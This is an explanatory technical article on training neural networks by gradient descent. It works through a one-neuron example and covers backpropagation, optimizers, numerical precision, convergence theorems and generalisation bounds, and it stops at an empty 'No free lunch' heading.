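# Neural networks as differentiable functions trained by gradient descent: what the method does and what it does not guarantee

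## How a neural network is trained by gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses adjustable constants to turn one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand labels. In a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the input is text encoded as numbers, and the output is a probability for every word fragment (token) that could come next. Engineers start the constants at random values, measure how far the outputs are from the correct ones on a collection of examples, then change the constants slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this thousands or millions of times. Gradient descent is the basic method for choosing each change, and most methods used today are refinements of it.

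Four ingredients specify such a training run, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture is the fixed formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x and the adjustable constants θ into an output. The constants are the network's parameters, or weights. The data are the examples. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on those examples: often the average squared error, or for a language model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The learning rule says how to change θ, and in its plainest form it reads

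new θ = old θ − η · ∇L(old θ).

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases while the others stay fixed. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the size of the step.

Anyone with access to the training run can record every parameter, slope and loss value. Simon and colleagues say deep learning is hard to understand because the process is complex, not because it is secret. They also acknowledge that no unified theory yet explains why the results are so good.

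### One neuron and one data point

A network with two parameters is enough to show the rule at work, and several ways for it to fail. Take the architecture

f(x) = a · ReLU(b · x),

where ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Bent functions of this sort sit between the layers of larger networks, which without them would collapse into a single linear formula. Let the data be one example, x = 2 with right output y = 3, and let the loss be ½(f − y)².

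The parameters start at a = 1 and b = 0.5, so b·x is 1, the output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. The slope for a is −2 and the slope for b is −4, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. A step with η = 0.1 gives a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, which raises the output to 2.16 and lowers the loss to 0.353. A second step with the same η brings the output to 2.98 and the loss to about 0.0003.

With η = 0.5, the first step from the same start gives a = 2 and b = 2.5, which raises the output to 10 and the loss to 24.5. The gradient was correct, but it describes the loss only near the point where it was computed, and this step went far past that. How long a step is too long depends on how sharply the loss curves there. The slopes are now 35 and 28, so the next step sends a to −15.5 and b to −11.5. With b negative, the ReLU outputs 0 for x = 2. The loss falls to 4.5, but both slopes are zero, so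 later steps change neither a nor b.

Training can also begin in that condition. At a = 1 and b = −0.5, the output is 0 and the loss is 4.5. Both slopes are 0 because a small change in either parameter leaves the output at 0, so gradient descent doesn't change the parameters at any learning rate. A setting where the whole gradient is zero is called a stationary point. This one is a poor solution because other parameters give zero loss, but gradient descent cannot reach them from here. In a network with many neurons and many examples, a neuron that outputs 0 for one input may be active for another, so the whole gradient need not vanish.

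When training succeeds, it ends with b positive and 2ab = 3. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this (such as a = 1 with b = 1.5, or a = 3 with b = 0.5), and all of them compute the same function, which is 1.5x for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. So every perfect fit outputs 0 at x = −2. This 0 comes from the architecture, since the data contain nothing about negative inputs. If the ReLU were removed, so that f(x) = a·b·x, every perfect fit would output −3 at x = −2, and if it were replaced with an absolute value, the output would be 3.

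### Backpropagation

The slopes −2 and −4 come from the chain rule of calculus. If one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the slope from the first to the third is the product of the two slopes. A forward pass computes the output and stores every intermediate value. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule in a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works towards the input, multiplying by one local slope at a time.

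| Quantity | Value on the forward pass | Slope of the loss with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| u = b·x | 1 | −2 × 1 = −2 (the ReLU's slope at u = 1 is 1) |
| h = ReLU(u) | 1 | −2 × a = −2 |
| f = a·h | 1 | f − y = −2 |
| L = ½(f − y)² | 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the bottom up. Each parameter's slope then takes one multiplication. The slope for a is −2 × h = −2, and the slope for b is −2 × x = −4.

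The backward pass saves computation by reusing slopes. Both slopes in the example use the −2 at f, and in a deep network millions of parameters in the early layers use the slopes already worked out for the later ones. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing the full gradient takes always less than 6 times, and typically 2 to 3 times, as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many parameters there are. Another method is to change each parameter slightly and measure the effect on the loss. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.98005, which gives an estimated slope of −1.995, close to the true value. But this method needs a separate evaluation for every parameter. On a test function from physical chemistry with 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that it took about 29 times the computation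 of one evaluation, compared with about 2 times for the backward pass. It is impractical for current models. The language model in the Chinese company DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main part, so a single training step would take about 552 billion evaluations.

Backpropagation uses extra memory because the backward pass needs the stored intermediate values, and in the worst case their number grows with the number of operations. Programs can save memory by discarding some of these values and recomputing them when needed. Baydin and colleagues trace published versions of backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, and report that it was independently rediscovered several times before David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised it in 1986.

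### Batches, momentum and Adam

The loss is an average over all the examples, so computing its exact gradient requires a pass through the whole collection. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch for each step. Suppose the one-neuron network has a second example, x = 1 with y = 1. At a = 1, b = 0.5, the slopes are −2 and −4 for the first example and −0.25 and −0.5 for the second. The exact gradient is their average, −1.125 and −2.25. A batch of one gives a step that is too large or too small, but correct on average. No setting of a and b fits both examples. At the best compromise, the two examples' slopes cancel but are not zero, so SGD with a fixed learning rate keeps jittering around it.

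A batch is small only relative to the full dataset. The DeepSeek run used 100.6 million tokens in every batch, about two millionths of its 45 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 447,000 steps. Its learning rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for more than half of the data, then fell gradually to a tenth of that value. In this kind of training, the right answers are the tokens that follow in the text. Later stages often use a reward instead of a right answer, with the same sort of parameter steps.

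Almost nobody trains a large model with the bare rule. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average, M ← βM + (1 − β)G, where G is the new gradient and β is a number such as 0.95. The average keeps its size where successive gradients agree and shrinks where they flip back and forth. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed also keeping a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and dividing the first average by the square root of the second. This gives each parameter its own step size, and multiplying all of one parameter's slopes by a constant barely changes its steps. In the example, a first Adam step with η = 0.1 raises both a and b by 0.1 although one slope is twice the other, so Adam does not go straight down the gradient. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at each step.

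Muon, a more recent method, departs further from it. Most parameters are in matrices, and Muon takes the momentum for a whole matrix and approximately orthogonalises it, which makes the strength of the update more even across directions. The DeepSeek run used Muon for most of its weight matrices and AdamW for much of the remainder. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, with a growing advantage as batches got larger. On small models, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data. But AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. All these methods get their information about the loss from the gradients that backpropagation computes.

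### In what sense the function is differentiable

Most networks are not differentiable everywhere, and computer numbers have gaps between them, so slopes are not strictly defined on them. Networks are still called differentiable because the ideal formula has a slope at almost every parameter setting, software returns some number at the others, and training usually works despite both problems.

The ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. In the example, this matters when b is exactly 0. With a = 1, the loss is flat to the left of that point and falls with slope −6 to the right. The main software libraries use 0 for the ReLU's slope at zero, so the computed gradient is zero and training stays at loss 4.5. If they used 1 instead, the slope for b would be −6 and the next step would move b above 0.

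*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives counterexamples to common arguments that non-differentiable points can be ignored because they form a set of measure zero. It also proves correctness in a more careful sense. Part of the problem is that software differentiates programs rather than functions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the software returns a slope of 0. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) gives a program that outputs 0 for every input but whose computed slope at zero is 1.

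Finite arithmetic further weakens the guarantee that automatic differentiation is correct except on a set of measure zero. The numbers a computer can store are themselves a set of measure zero, so the exception could include all of them. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, largely addressed this problem by showing that if every neuron has its own additive constant (a bias), the computed gradient is correct wherever a true gradient exists. The share of storable parameter settings without a true gradient is at most the total number of kinks in the neurons' activation functions divided by the number of storable values. For a million ReLUs, which have one kink each, and 32-bit numbers, that is about 0.02 per cent. With 16-bit numbers, there are at most 65,536 storable values, so the bound exceeds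 100 per cent and provides no guarantee.

Experiments show the same dependence on precision. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits, with the same starting parameters and batches. The copies differed only in the slope that the software used for the ReLU at zero. They stayed identical for 64 steps. At step 65 the input to one ReLU was computed as exactly 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the copies diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic they never diverged. The researchers also drew 1,000 random parameter settings for a smaller network. The choice of slope changed the gradient of at least one example in all of the settings at 16 bits, in 40 per cent at 32 bits and in none at 64. Slopes other than 0 tended to hurt test accuracy, sometimes badly, though the effect was smaller with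 Adam. The default of 0 is therefore a reasonable convention, but the theorem that the choice almost never matters assumes exact real numbers.

Training has moved towards lower-precision numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most layers in a 4-bit format. Each 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, which are then multiplied by a scale factor shared across a block of numbers. Rounding this coarsely turns a smooth function into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so training uses an estimate of the slope of the original smooth function instead. The method also rounds gradients randomly to avoid errors that consistently favour one direction. A number three tenths of the way from one storable value to the next is rounded up with probability 0.3 and down otherwise, so its average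 after rounding equals the original number. About 15 per cent of the network had to stay in higher precision, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) also found that models of 8 and 30 billion parameters needed some high-precision layers.

Some architectures also contain discontinuities. For each token, every layer of the DeepSeek model selects 6 of 384 sub-networks ("experts") by score, and the output can change abruptly when one expert replaces another in the selection. Gradients still flow through the selected experts. To balance work among the experts, the engineers supplemented the gradient with a separate rule that, after each step, adjusts a correction to every expert's score according to how many tokens that expert received.

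### The standard account and three questions

*deep learning is function approximation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes the textbook view in plain words. Training a network means fitting a curve whose formula is flexible enough to approximate any function, given suitable parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters, using the derivative of an error measure, to improve the fit to example pairs of input and output. With enough examples, computing power and engineering skill, the fitted curve usually also gives good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples, which was not obvious in advance.

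Some readers of the essay disliked the phrase "function approximation". One objected that it leaves out how a network computes its outputs, which might involve something like a search. Another pointed out that an arbitrary function can take any values between its known points, so a good fit implies nothing about new inputs without some preference for simple functions. This reader added that nobody has defined simplicity in a way that matches what training finds. Both objections concern what the procedure produces rather than how it is described. The standard account of what it produces combines three questions that need different evidence.

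Whether training reaches a low loss can depend on the learning rate η and the starting parameters. The neuron reached a low loss with η = 0.1 from a good start, but failed to with η = 0.5 or when b started at −0.5.

Another question is whether the trained network works on new data from the same source. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, separates the error on the examples, which training minimises, from the error on the whole population of possible examples, which people want to be small. The trained neuron fits its single example perfectly. It is also right on every new positive input if the rule behind the data is y = 1.5x for positive x, but wrong on all of them if the rule is y = x + 1.

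Zero loss on test examples doesn't establish which function training has produced, because functions that agree on those examples can differ on inputs that the data source never supplies. Suppose the rule is y = 1.5x and every input is positive. The versions of the network with a ReLU, without one and with an absolute value can all reach zero loss and agree on every test example. At x = −2, they output 0, −3 and 3 respectively.

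## What theorems say about reaching a low loss

Explanations of why neural networks can fit data usually begin with the universal approximation theorem. In its best-known version, a network with one hidden layer (a single row of neurons between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like, if it has enough neurons. The activation function, which is the nonlinear function inside each neuron, must not be a polynomial, a condition the ReLU meets.

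The theorem establishes that a good parameter setting exists but does not address training. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, point out that the existence of a network that fits the data does not explain why gradient descent from a random start would find it. The one-neuron network, for example, stayed stuck at b = −0.5 although perfect fits existed. A theorem about training has to analyze the steps that gradient descent takes.

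### The descent lemma

Suppose that the curvature of the loss (its second derivative) is at most β in every direction and at every parameter setting. Then a step d away from θ keeps the loss below a parabola:

L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + (β/2)‖d‖²,

where ‖d‖ is the length of the step. Gradient descent takes d = −η∇L(θ). The middle term becomes −η‖∇L‖² and the last becomes (η²β/2)‖∇L‖², which gives the descent lemma:

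L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − ηβ/2)·‖∇L(old)‖².

The loss falls whenever η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L‖²/(2β).

Over T steps at that learning rate, the drops in loss add up to at most L₀ − L*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so at least one drop is no larger than (L₀ − L*)/T. At that step the squared length of the gradient is at most 2β(L₀ − L*)/T. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. With β = 10 and a gap of 2, for example, 400,000 steps guarantee a point where the gradient has length 0.01 or less.

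But the bound guarantees only a small gradient, and the stuck neuron has a small gradient even though its loss is high. According to *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a stationary point is all that gradient descent is known to find in polynomial time for losses in general, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

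Real networks violate the curvature assumption. The slope jumps at a ReLU's kink, so no finite β bounds the curvature there. Smooth networks violate the assumption too, because their curvature grows with the weights. In the one-neuron example, the largest curvature is 5 at the start (a = 1, b = 0.5). It stays below 7.5 during the successful step with η = 0.1, so the lemma guarantees that the loss drops by at least 1.25. The actual drop was 1.65. The failed step with η = 0.5 ended where the curvature is about 55, which lowers the threshold 2/β from 0.4 to below 0.04. Ordinary training often uses step sizes above this threshold, as later measurements show.

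### Saddle points and bad local minima

Some stationary points are saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Without its ReLU, the one-neuron network has a saddle at a = b = 0, with a loss of 4.5. From there, the loss falls if a and b increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases.

Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle. Du, Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem that if the loss is smooth, η is below 1/β and gradient descent converges at all, then with probability one it converges to a point where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. The theorem does not limit how many steps this takes. Take the loss x₁² − x₂², which has a saddle at zero, with η = 1/4. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5, so x₂ takes 35 steps to pass 1 if it starts at 10⁻⁶, and 69 if it starts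 at 10⁻¹².

Gradient descent therefore loses little time at one saddle, but it can lose a great deal over a long series of them. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth loss in d variables on which gradient descent passes near d saddles in turn. The longer it stays near one saddle, the closer it comes to the next, so each delay is longer than the one before by a constant factor and the total time grows exponentially with d. This happens from an ordinary random starting point in a cube. Adding a small random step whenever the gradient becomes small makes every escape take about the same time, so the total time becomes polynomial in d. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found exponential delay with only two variables. The batches in SGD also add randomness, but the theorem assumes random steps that are equally likely in every direction,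 which batches don't provide. The proofs also need a loss whose curvature changes gradually, which rules out ReLU networks.

Even if gradient descent escapes every saddle, it may still end at a bad local minimum. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) reviews results showing that two-layer ReLU networks can have local minima with a positive loss even when another network of the same kind produced the data, so a perfect fit exists. Some theorems exclude bad minima. One, which Du, Poczós and colleagues credit to Soudry and Carmon (2016), covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and at least as many first-layer weights as training examples. In these networks, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero training error, but nobody has shown that gradient descent ends at such a minimum.

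Gradient descent can be slow even when every minimum of the loss is global. Under suitable conditions, this is true of deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. Petit and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on these networks from a standard random start can take time exponential in the depth, even when every layer is a single number.

### Worst cases and parity functions

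A theorem that gradient descent quickly reaches the lowest loss for every network and dataset would contradict most computer scientists' belief that no algorithm solves all NP-complete problems in polynomial time. No such algorithm is known. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

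Their proof encodes another hard problem, set splitting, as a training set. The task is to divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls wholly inside one group. Each item becomes an input with a 1 for that item only, labelled negative. Each listed subset becomes an input with 1s for all its members, labelled positive, and the all-zero input is also positive. Each of the two hidden neurons defines a plane in the input space, and the items each plane separates from the all-zero input form one group. If a listed subset fell wholly inside one group, that group's plane would also separate the subset's positive input from the all-zero input, and the network would misclassify it. A few extra examples exclude other ways of fitting the data.

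Later work extended the hardness result to some continuous activation functions. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen and colleagues, proves that deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

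All of these are worst-case results. They show that some training sets are hard, but engineers may never need to train on those. Engineers can also change the network. Blum and Rivest describe a variant of their network that is also NP-complete to train, then show that a single neuron can fit the same examples, and can be trained in polynomial time, if its inputs include all products of pairs of the original inputs. Large networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data are very different from the three-neuron case.

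Parity functions are a clearer example, because they are easy for an ordinary program to learn but hard for gradient descent. The input is d random bits, and the correct output is +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the bits is even or odd. An ordinary program can find the subset by solving linear equations, using a number of examples proportional to d. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a ReLU network with 10d hidden neurons, enough to represent every parity function. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

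Their explanation is that the gradient depends very little on the target. For squared loss, the gradient has two parts. One is the same for every target, and the other is an average of the target's output times the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights. Because the 2^d possible parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squared sizes of the second part, summed over all parities, are at most G², the mean squared length of those slopes. So for a parity chosen at random, the expected squared size is at most G²/2^d, whatever the architecture. At d = 30 this is about a billionth of G², and a batch would need on the order of a billion examples to reduce its sampling noise to that level.

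This is strong evidence, but it does not prove the task impossible for SGD. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random examples. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) adds that SGD can learn any parity if the network is contrived so that its training in effect carries out the equation-solving.

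For ordinary networks they proved a negative result that also covers a single parity fixed in advance, such as the parity of all the bits. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the parity of a subset of the bits with one more neuron than the subset has bits. But if training starts from Gaussian random weights and adds Gaussian noise at every step, the number of steps needed for any meaningful progress grows exponentially with the size of the subset. The constants are loose, so for a 30-bit parity the bound rules out success only within the first few steps. The theorem assumes that all input bits are independent and that the loss rewards correlation with the target. Most real data are easier to learn from. No smaller group of bits carries any information about a parity, whereas in English text the last word alone helps to predict the next.

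### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The main positive results follow the network's errors instead of its parameters. Take n examples, write rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient is the sum of rⱼ∇f(xⱼ) over all examples j, where ∇f(xⱼ) lists the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. If the steps are so small that training is a continuous motion (gradient flow), the parameters move at the rate dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, each error then changes at the rate

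drᵢ/dt = ∇f(xᵢ)·dθ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ),

or, for all the errors at once, dr/dt = −K·r. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction to example j also changes the output on example i.

The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but K usually changes as the parameters move. Linearising the network removes that difficulty. Replace f(x; θ) with its tangent at the start, f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). This is still a bent function of x but a straight-line function of the parameters, so its slopes, and therefore K, stay constant. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K, which means that r·Kr ≥ λ‖r‖² for every r. Then

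d‖r‖²/dt = −2 r·Kr ≤ −2λ‖r‖², so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−2λt)‖r(0)‖².

If λ is positive, the loss goes to zero exponentially fast for any labels. If λ is zero, some combination of errors may never shrink.

In the one-neuron network with the single example x = 2, K is one number, equal to 4(a² + b²) for positive b. It is 5 at the good start and 0 at b = −0.5, where training was stuck. Adding the second example, x = 1 with y = 1, makes K a matrix, with rows (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.25) at the good start. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, which is consistent with the fact that no setting of a and b fits both examples.

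Many neurons with different random weights make a zero eigenvalue unlikely. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the kernel for an infinitely wide ReLU layer with inputs of length 1. The entry for two inputs at an angle φ is cos φ·(π − φ)/(2π), which is ½ for an input with itself. For two examples 60 degrees apart, the smallest eigenvalue is ⅓. At 1 degree it is about 0.003, so the difference between the two outputs takes over a hundred times as long to learn. Two identical inputs give an eigenvalue of zero, and no network can fit them if their labels differ.

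Du and colleagues turned this into a theorem about finite networks with one hidden ReLU layer, where only that layer's weights are trained. They showed that λ is positive in the infinite-width limit if no two inputs are parallel, and that K at the start of training is close to this limit if there are many neurons. Each neuron in a wide network contributes little to the output, so its weights need to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. Few ReLUs then switch on or off, and λ stays above half its limiting value. The errors therefore shrink exponentially, which keeps the total weight change small enough for this bound on λ to hold throughout training, and the loss goes to zero.

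The required width grows as n⁶, with further factors for a small λ and for the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ neurons, nearly two million times the number of parameters in the DeepSeek model's main part. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* reports a similar result for SGD on deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, again with a size polynomial in n. That proof also must account for the ReLU's kinks, because a step against the gradient of a non-smooth loss can in principle raise the loss. Later work has lowered the requirement for plain gradient descent to about n^(5/3) neurons for one hidden layer and n² per layer for deep networks, according to the comparison in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026). For 1,000 examples, that is about 100,000 neurons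 for one hidden layer and a million per layer for deep networks.

Besides assuming unrealistic widths, these proofs keep the parameters close to their starting values (so-called lazy training), whereas the internal features of useful networks usually change a great deal. Simon and colleagues object that linearised networks do not learn features, often need too many examples as a result, and avoid the non-convex part of the problem. They also mention evidence that fine-tuning a language model, a short further training of an already capable network, is nearly linear, so the theory may describe that stage better than the long training before it.

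### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The kernel argument is an instance of a more general one. A non-negative loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition on a region if, for some positive μ,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ·L(θ)

everywhere in it. Within such a region, every stationary point has zero loss. Putting the condition into the descent lemma with η = 1/β gives L(new) ≤ (1 − μ/(2β))·L(old), so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the loss. For the squared loss above, ‖∇L‖² equals r·Kr, which is at least 2λL. A lower bound on λ is therefore a PL condition with μ = 2λ.

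Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that the PL condition suits large networks better than the traditional assumption of convexity, meaning a bowl-shaped loss. With more parameters than examples, the perfect fits usually form a curved surface. Halfway between two of the one-neuron network's perfect fits (a = 1, b = 1.5 and a = 3, b = 0.5), the output is 4 and the loss is ½. A convex loss would be zero there too. Liu and colleagues proved that if the PL condition holds in a ball around the starting point, with a radius of order 1/μ, the ball contains a perfect fit and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. Sufficiently wide networks meet this requirement.

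The condition fails when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. With m parameters and n examples, K is an n × n matrix of rank at most m. If m is smaller than n, its smallest eigenvalue is zero at every parameter setting, and, as *Fit without fear* (2021) notes, the condition becomes trivial. Large language models are in this situation. The DeepSeek model, for example, trained on about 80 tokens for every parameter in its main part. For such models, Liu and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the condition holds only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then provably reduces the loss to roughly that threshold. They conjecture that large models behave this way during training, but this has not been proved.

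Convergence can be proved without requiring a very wide network. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, starts from a condition on the loss L near the starting point. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L within distance r of the start, leaving out points where the loss is already zero. If the initial loss L₀ satisfies 4L₀ < r²α, gradient flow reaches zero loss while staying within that distance, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps. Along the flow, √L falls by at least √α/2 for every unit of distance travelled, so the whole path is no longer than 2√L₀/√α, which is less than r under this condition.

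Chatterjee then showed that networks of any fixed width and depth can pass the test. The activation functions must be smooth, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The starting point is unusual, with first-layer weights of zero, positive weights in the other hidden layers and large positive weights in the output layer. In experiments with two hidden layers of five neurons, the loss fell exponentially from this start but did not reliably reach zero from standard random starts. For random starts, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of success, with a lower bound that is exponentially small in the number of parameters after the first layer.

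Real training violates the theorem's assumption that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many numbers per input as there are examples. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers, so the theorem covers at most 784 such images. With linearly independent inputs, even one hidden neuron can fit any labels, as Chatterjee points out. The theorem concerns the training loss of full-batch gradient descent and gives no guarantee for new data.

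### Proofs that let the parameters move

Two results from 2026 drop the requirement that weights stay near their starting values. Tsipory and colleagues do this with a training rule that adds random noise of constant strength in every direction and pulls the weights gently towards zero. An inequality modelled on the second law of thermodynamics limits how far the probability distribution of the weights can drift from the initial one. Individual weights can move far, but settings that were extremely rare at the start, such as those where K has a near-zero eigenvalue, remain rare. The expected loss therefore falls exponentially to a floor.

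Less noise lowers the floor on the loss but requires wider layers. For standard networks, the required width grows roughly as n² with one hidden layer and n³ with more, so 1,000 examples would take about a billion neurons per layer in a deep network. This is more width than the older proofs require, because the theorem lets the weights move. In experiments with one hidden layer, the slopes of the outputs turned well away from their starting directions. For such networks, Tsipory and colleagues also proved that switching the noise off after a suitable time brings the loss to zero with high probability. The theorem assumes continuous time, squared loss and smooth activations, and its noise is equally strong in all directions, unlike the noise from SGD's batches.

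Petit and colleagues instead let the number of neurons go to infinity, scaling the network so that each neuron still moves substantially. They describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' parameters. Under their conditions, for every suboptimal distribution there is a region of parameter space where neurons keep growing and push the network away from that distribution. A starting distribution that covers the whole space always has some neurons in this region, so training cannot settle at a suboptimal distribution. The result covers networks with one hidden layer and common smooth activations, including GELU and SiLU. It also covers a single layer of attention, the component of language models that combines information from different positions in the text.

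Real networks have finitely many neurons and many layers. The theorem also assumes that training converges, and proves only that the limit then has the lowest possible loss. Petit and colleagues write that a general theory "remains elusive" for finite nonlinear networks started anywhere, without special structure, a favourable starting region or the lazy scaling.

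## What theorems say about performance on new data

Convergence theorems do not establish how a network will perform on new data. Other theorems address this through the generalisation gap, which is a network's true error minus its training error. For a network that assigns labels, the training error is the fraction of the n training examples it mislabels, and the true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source.

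The gap is easy to bound for a function chosen before seeing the data. If the examples are independent draws from the source, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For n = 50,000, the excess is below 0.55 percentage points with at least 95 per cent probability. The same calculation applies to test sets, because engineers fix the network before evaluating it on the test examples. It doesn't apply to the training examples, because training picks the function for its low error on them. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets every toss right, but that person still has an even chance on the next toss.

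### Capacity and uniform convergence

Classical learning theory deals with this problem by bounding the gap between training error and true error for every function that training could return. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard version. A class of functions has the uniform convergence property if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, enough examples will bring training error and true error within ε of each other for all functions in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed can depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every source of data. Training error is then a good guide to true error for whichever function training picks.

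A class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite. Capacity measures how flexibly a class can fit labels. With two labels, the usual measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways, but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Capacity is different from the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite. For a class of VC dimension d, the gap is at most of order √(d·ln n/n), where n is the number of examples, so a useful guarantee requires n to be much larger than d.

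Large networks do not meet this condition. If a network can fit every labelling of its n training inputs, d is at least n and the bound exceeds 1, which is uninformative because no error rate is above 1. The bound based on Rademacher complexity is also uninformative for such a network. Rademacher complexity is the average agreement between random labels of +1 and −1 and the function in the class that matches them best, where 1 means perfect agreement. The bound on the true error is the training error plus twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small term for chance. A network that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, so the bound is above 2.

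Ordinary training can fit even randomly assigned labels, as experiments described in a later section show, so the functions gradient descent can reach include many that fit the training data perfectly and predict nothing. This counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class, to which the classical guarantee could apply. If noise in real labels makes even the best possible function err on a fraction q of new examples, a network that fits every training example has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on new examples. This is true however many training examples there are, so noise also rules out any bound on the gap that shrinks to zero for such a network.

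These results don't prove that large networks must do badly on new data. Uniform convergence is a guarantee for every possible source of data, and a class of functions without it may still do well on the sources that exist. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a blog essay, recounts how Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat drew a stronger conclusion in 1992, arguing that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. They reasoned that a class flexible enough to contain a good function would need too many examples to identify it, so engineers would have to build important properties in by hand.

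### No free lunch

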